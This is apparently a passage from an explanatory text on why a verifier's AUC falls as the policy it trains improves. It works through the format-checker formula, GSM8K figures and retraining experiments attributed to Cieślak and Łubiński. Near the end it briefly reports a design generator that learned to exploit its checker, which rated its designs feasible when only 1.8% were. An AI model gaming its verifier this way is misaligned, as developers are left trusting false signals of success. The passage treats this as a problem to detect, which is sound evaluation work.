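In these examples, the mix changed because the model moved to a different hospital or state, but it can also change because part of the system improves. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied this in language model training in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. A checker (or "verifier") is a model that scores whether an answer meets a requirement. Developers use its scores to train a language model, which they call the policy, or to pick the best of several answers.

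A checker may score only one of two requirements that an answer must meet. On GSM8K, the school mathematics questions mentioned earlier, an answer succeeded only if its result was in a box and correct, but the checker scored only the format. The researchers computed the checker's AUC against overall success, so the positives were answers that met both requirements and the negatives were all the others.

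These negatives form two subgroups. Some answers have the wrong format, which the checker should detect. Others have the right format but a wrong result, which it was never meant to detect. If q is the share of failures with the right format, then

AUC = (1 − q) × own AUC + q × cross AUC

The own AUC compares successes with failures of format, and the cross AUC compares successes with answers that fail only on correctness.

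A perfect format checker gives 1 to every answer with the right format and 0 to every other answer. All successes score 1. They outrank every failure of format, so the own AUC is 1. They tie with every failure that has the right format, so the cross AUC is ½. The overall AUC is therefore

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

As the policy learns the format, format failures disappear and q rises towards 1. A perfect checker's AUC then falls towards 0.5, although the checker hasn't changed. The real checker's results were very similar.

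| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Answers that meet both requirements | 30% | 65% |
| Share of failures with the right format (q) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Checker's own AUC | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Checker's cross AUC | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| **Checker's overall AUC** | **0.92** | **0.51** |
| Overall AUC of a perfect checker | 0.92 | 0.52 |

We can split the fall in AUC into two parts, as at the start of this section. Applying the new q to the old own and cross AUCs gives an overall AUC of about 0.53, so the change in mix accounts for roughly 0.39 of the 0.41 fall.

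After training, the overall AUC also can't be used to judge how well the checker does its real job. With an overall AUC of 0.51 and q at 0.96, the own AUC could be anything from 0 to 1. Before training, the overall AUC was 0.92 and q was 0.16, so the own AUC was at least 0.90.

A developer who relies on this score may replace a good checker with a worse one. In a task where a model designs engines, a learned checker for feasible designs had an AUC of 0.532 against overall success, while a perfect checker would have had 0.515. The learned checker scored higher because its output also slightly predicted whether a design met the other requirement. This didn't happen on GSM8K, where the checker's cross AUC was below 0.5.

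Retraining the checker on the policy's latest answers can do more damage. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with models that design programs for analysing heart signals, where the checker had to recognise designs that fit a device's limits on memory and speed. Retraining on recent designs labelled by overall success lowered the checker's AUC for that requirement from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91, depending on the setting. Labelling the designs by whether they fit the limits prevented most of the damage, but in one setting the AUC still fell to 0.77 because too few of the recent designs exceeded the limits for the checker to learn from. Adding older designs that included such failures kept the AUC at 1.00.

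For testing, developers can similarly keep a stored set of answers that includes plenty of format failures and test every version of the checker on it. Or they can label the cause of each new failure and compute the own AUC directly, but this takes far more labelling as the policy improves. Finding 50 format failures takes about 60 labelled failures when q is 0.16 and 1,250 when it is 0.96.

A fixed mix removes the effect of q, but the stored failures may stop resembling new ones. In one test by Cieślak and Łubiński, the own AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.821 on unfamiliar cases, and a forecast based on the old value was off by 0.10. A falling AUC can also be a sign of a real problem. In another engine experiment, a design generator learned to exploit the checker, which rated the generator's designs as almost certainly feasible when only 1.8% were.

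The formula for a perfect checker is exact, but the evidence about its practical importance is limited. The GSM8K result comes from 500 questions and three training runs of one kind of language model. The retraining experiment used small checkers and a requirement that a computer can verify exactly, and nobody has repeated it with a checker the size of a large language model. Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any developer runs this exact cycle of testing and retraining. The problem arises only when developers test a checker against overall success, so they can avoid it by testing against labels for the checker's own requirement, if they have reliable ones.
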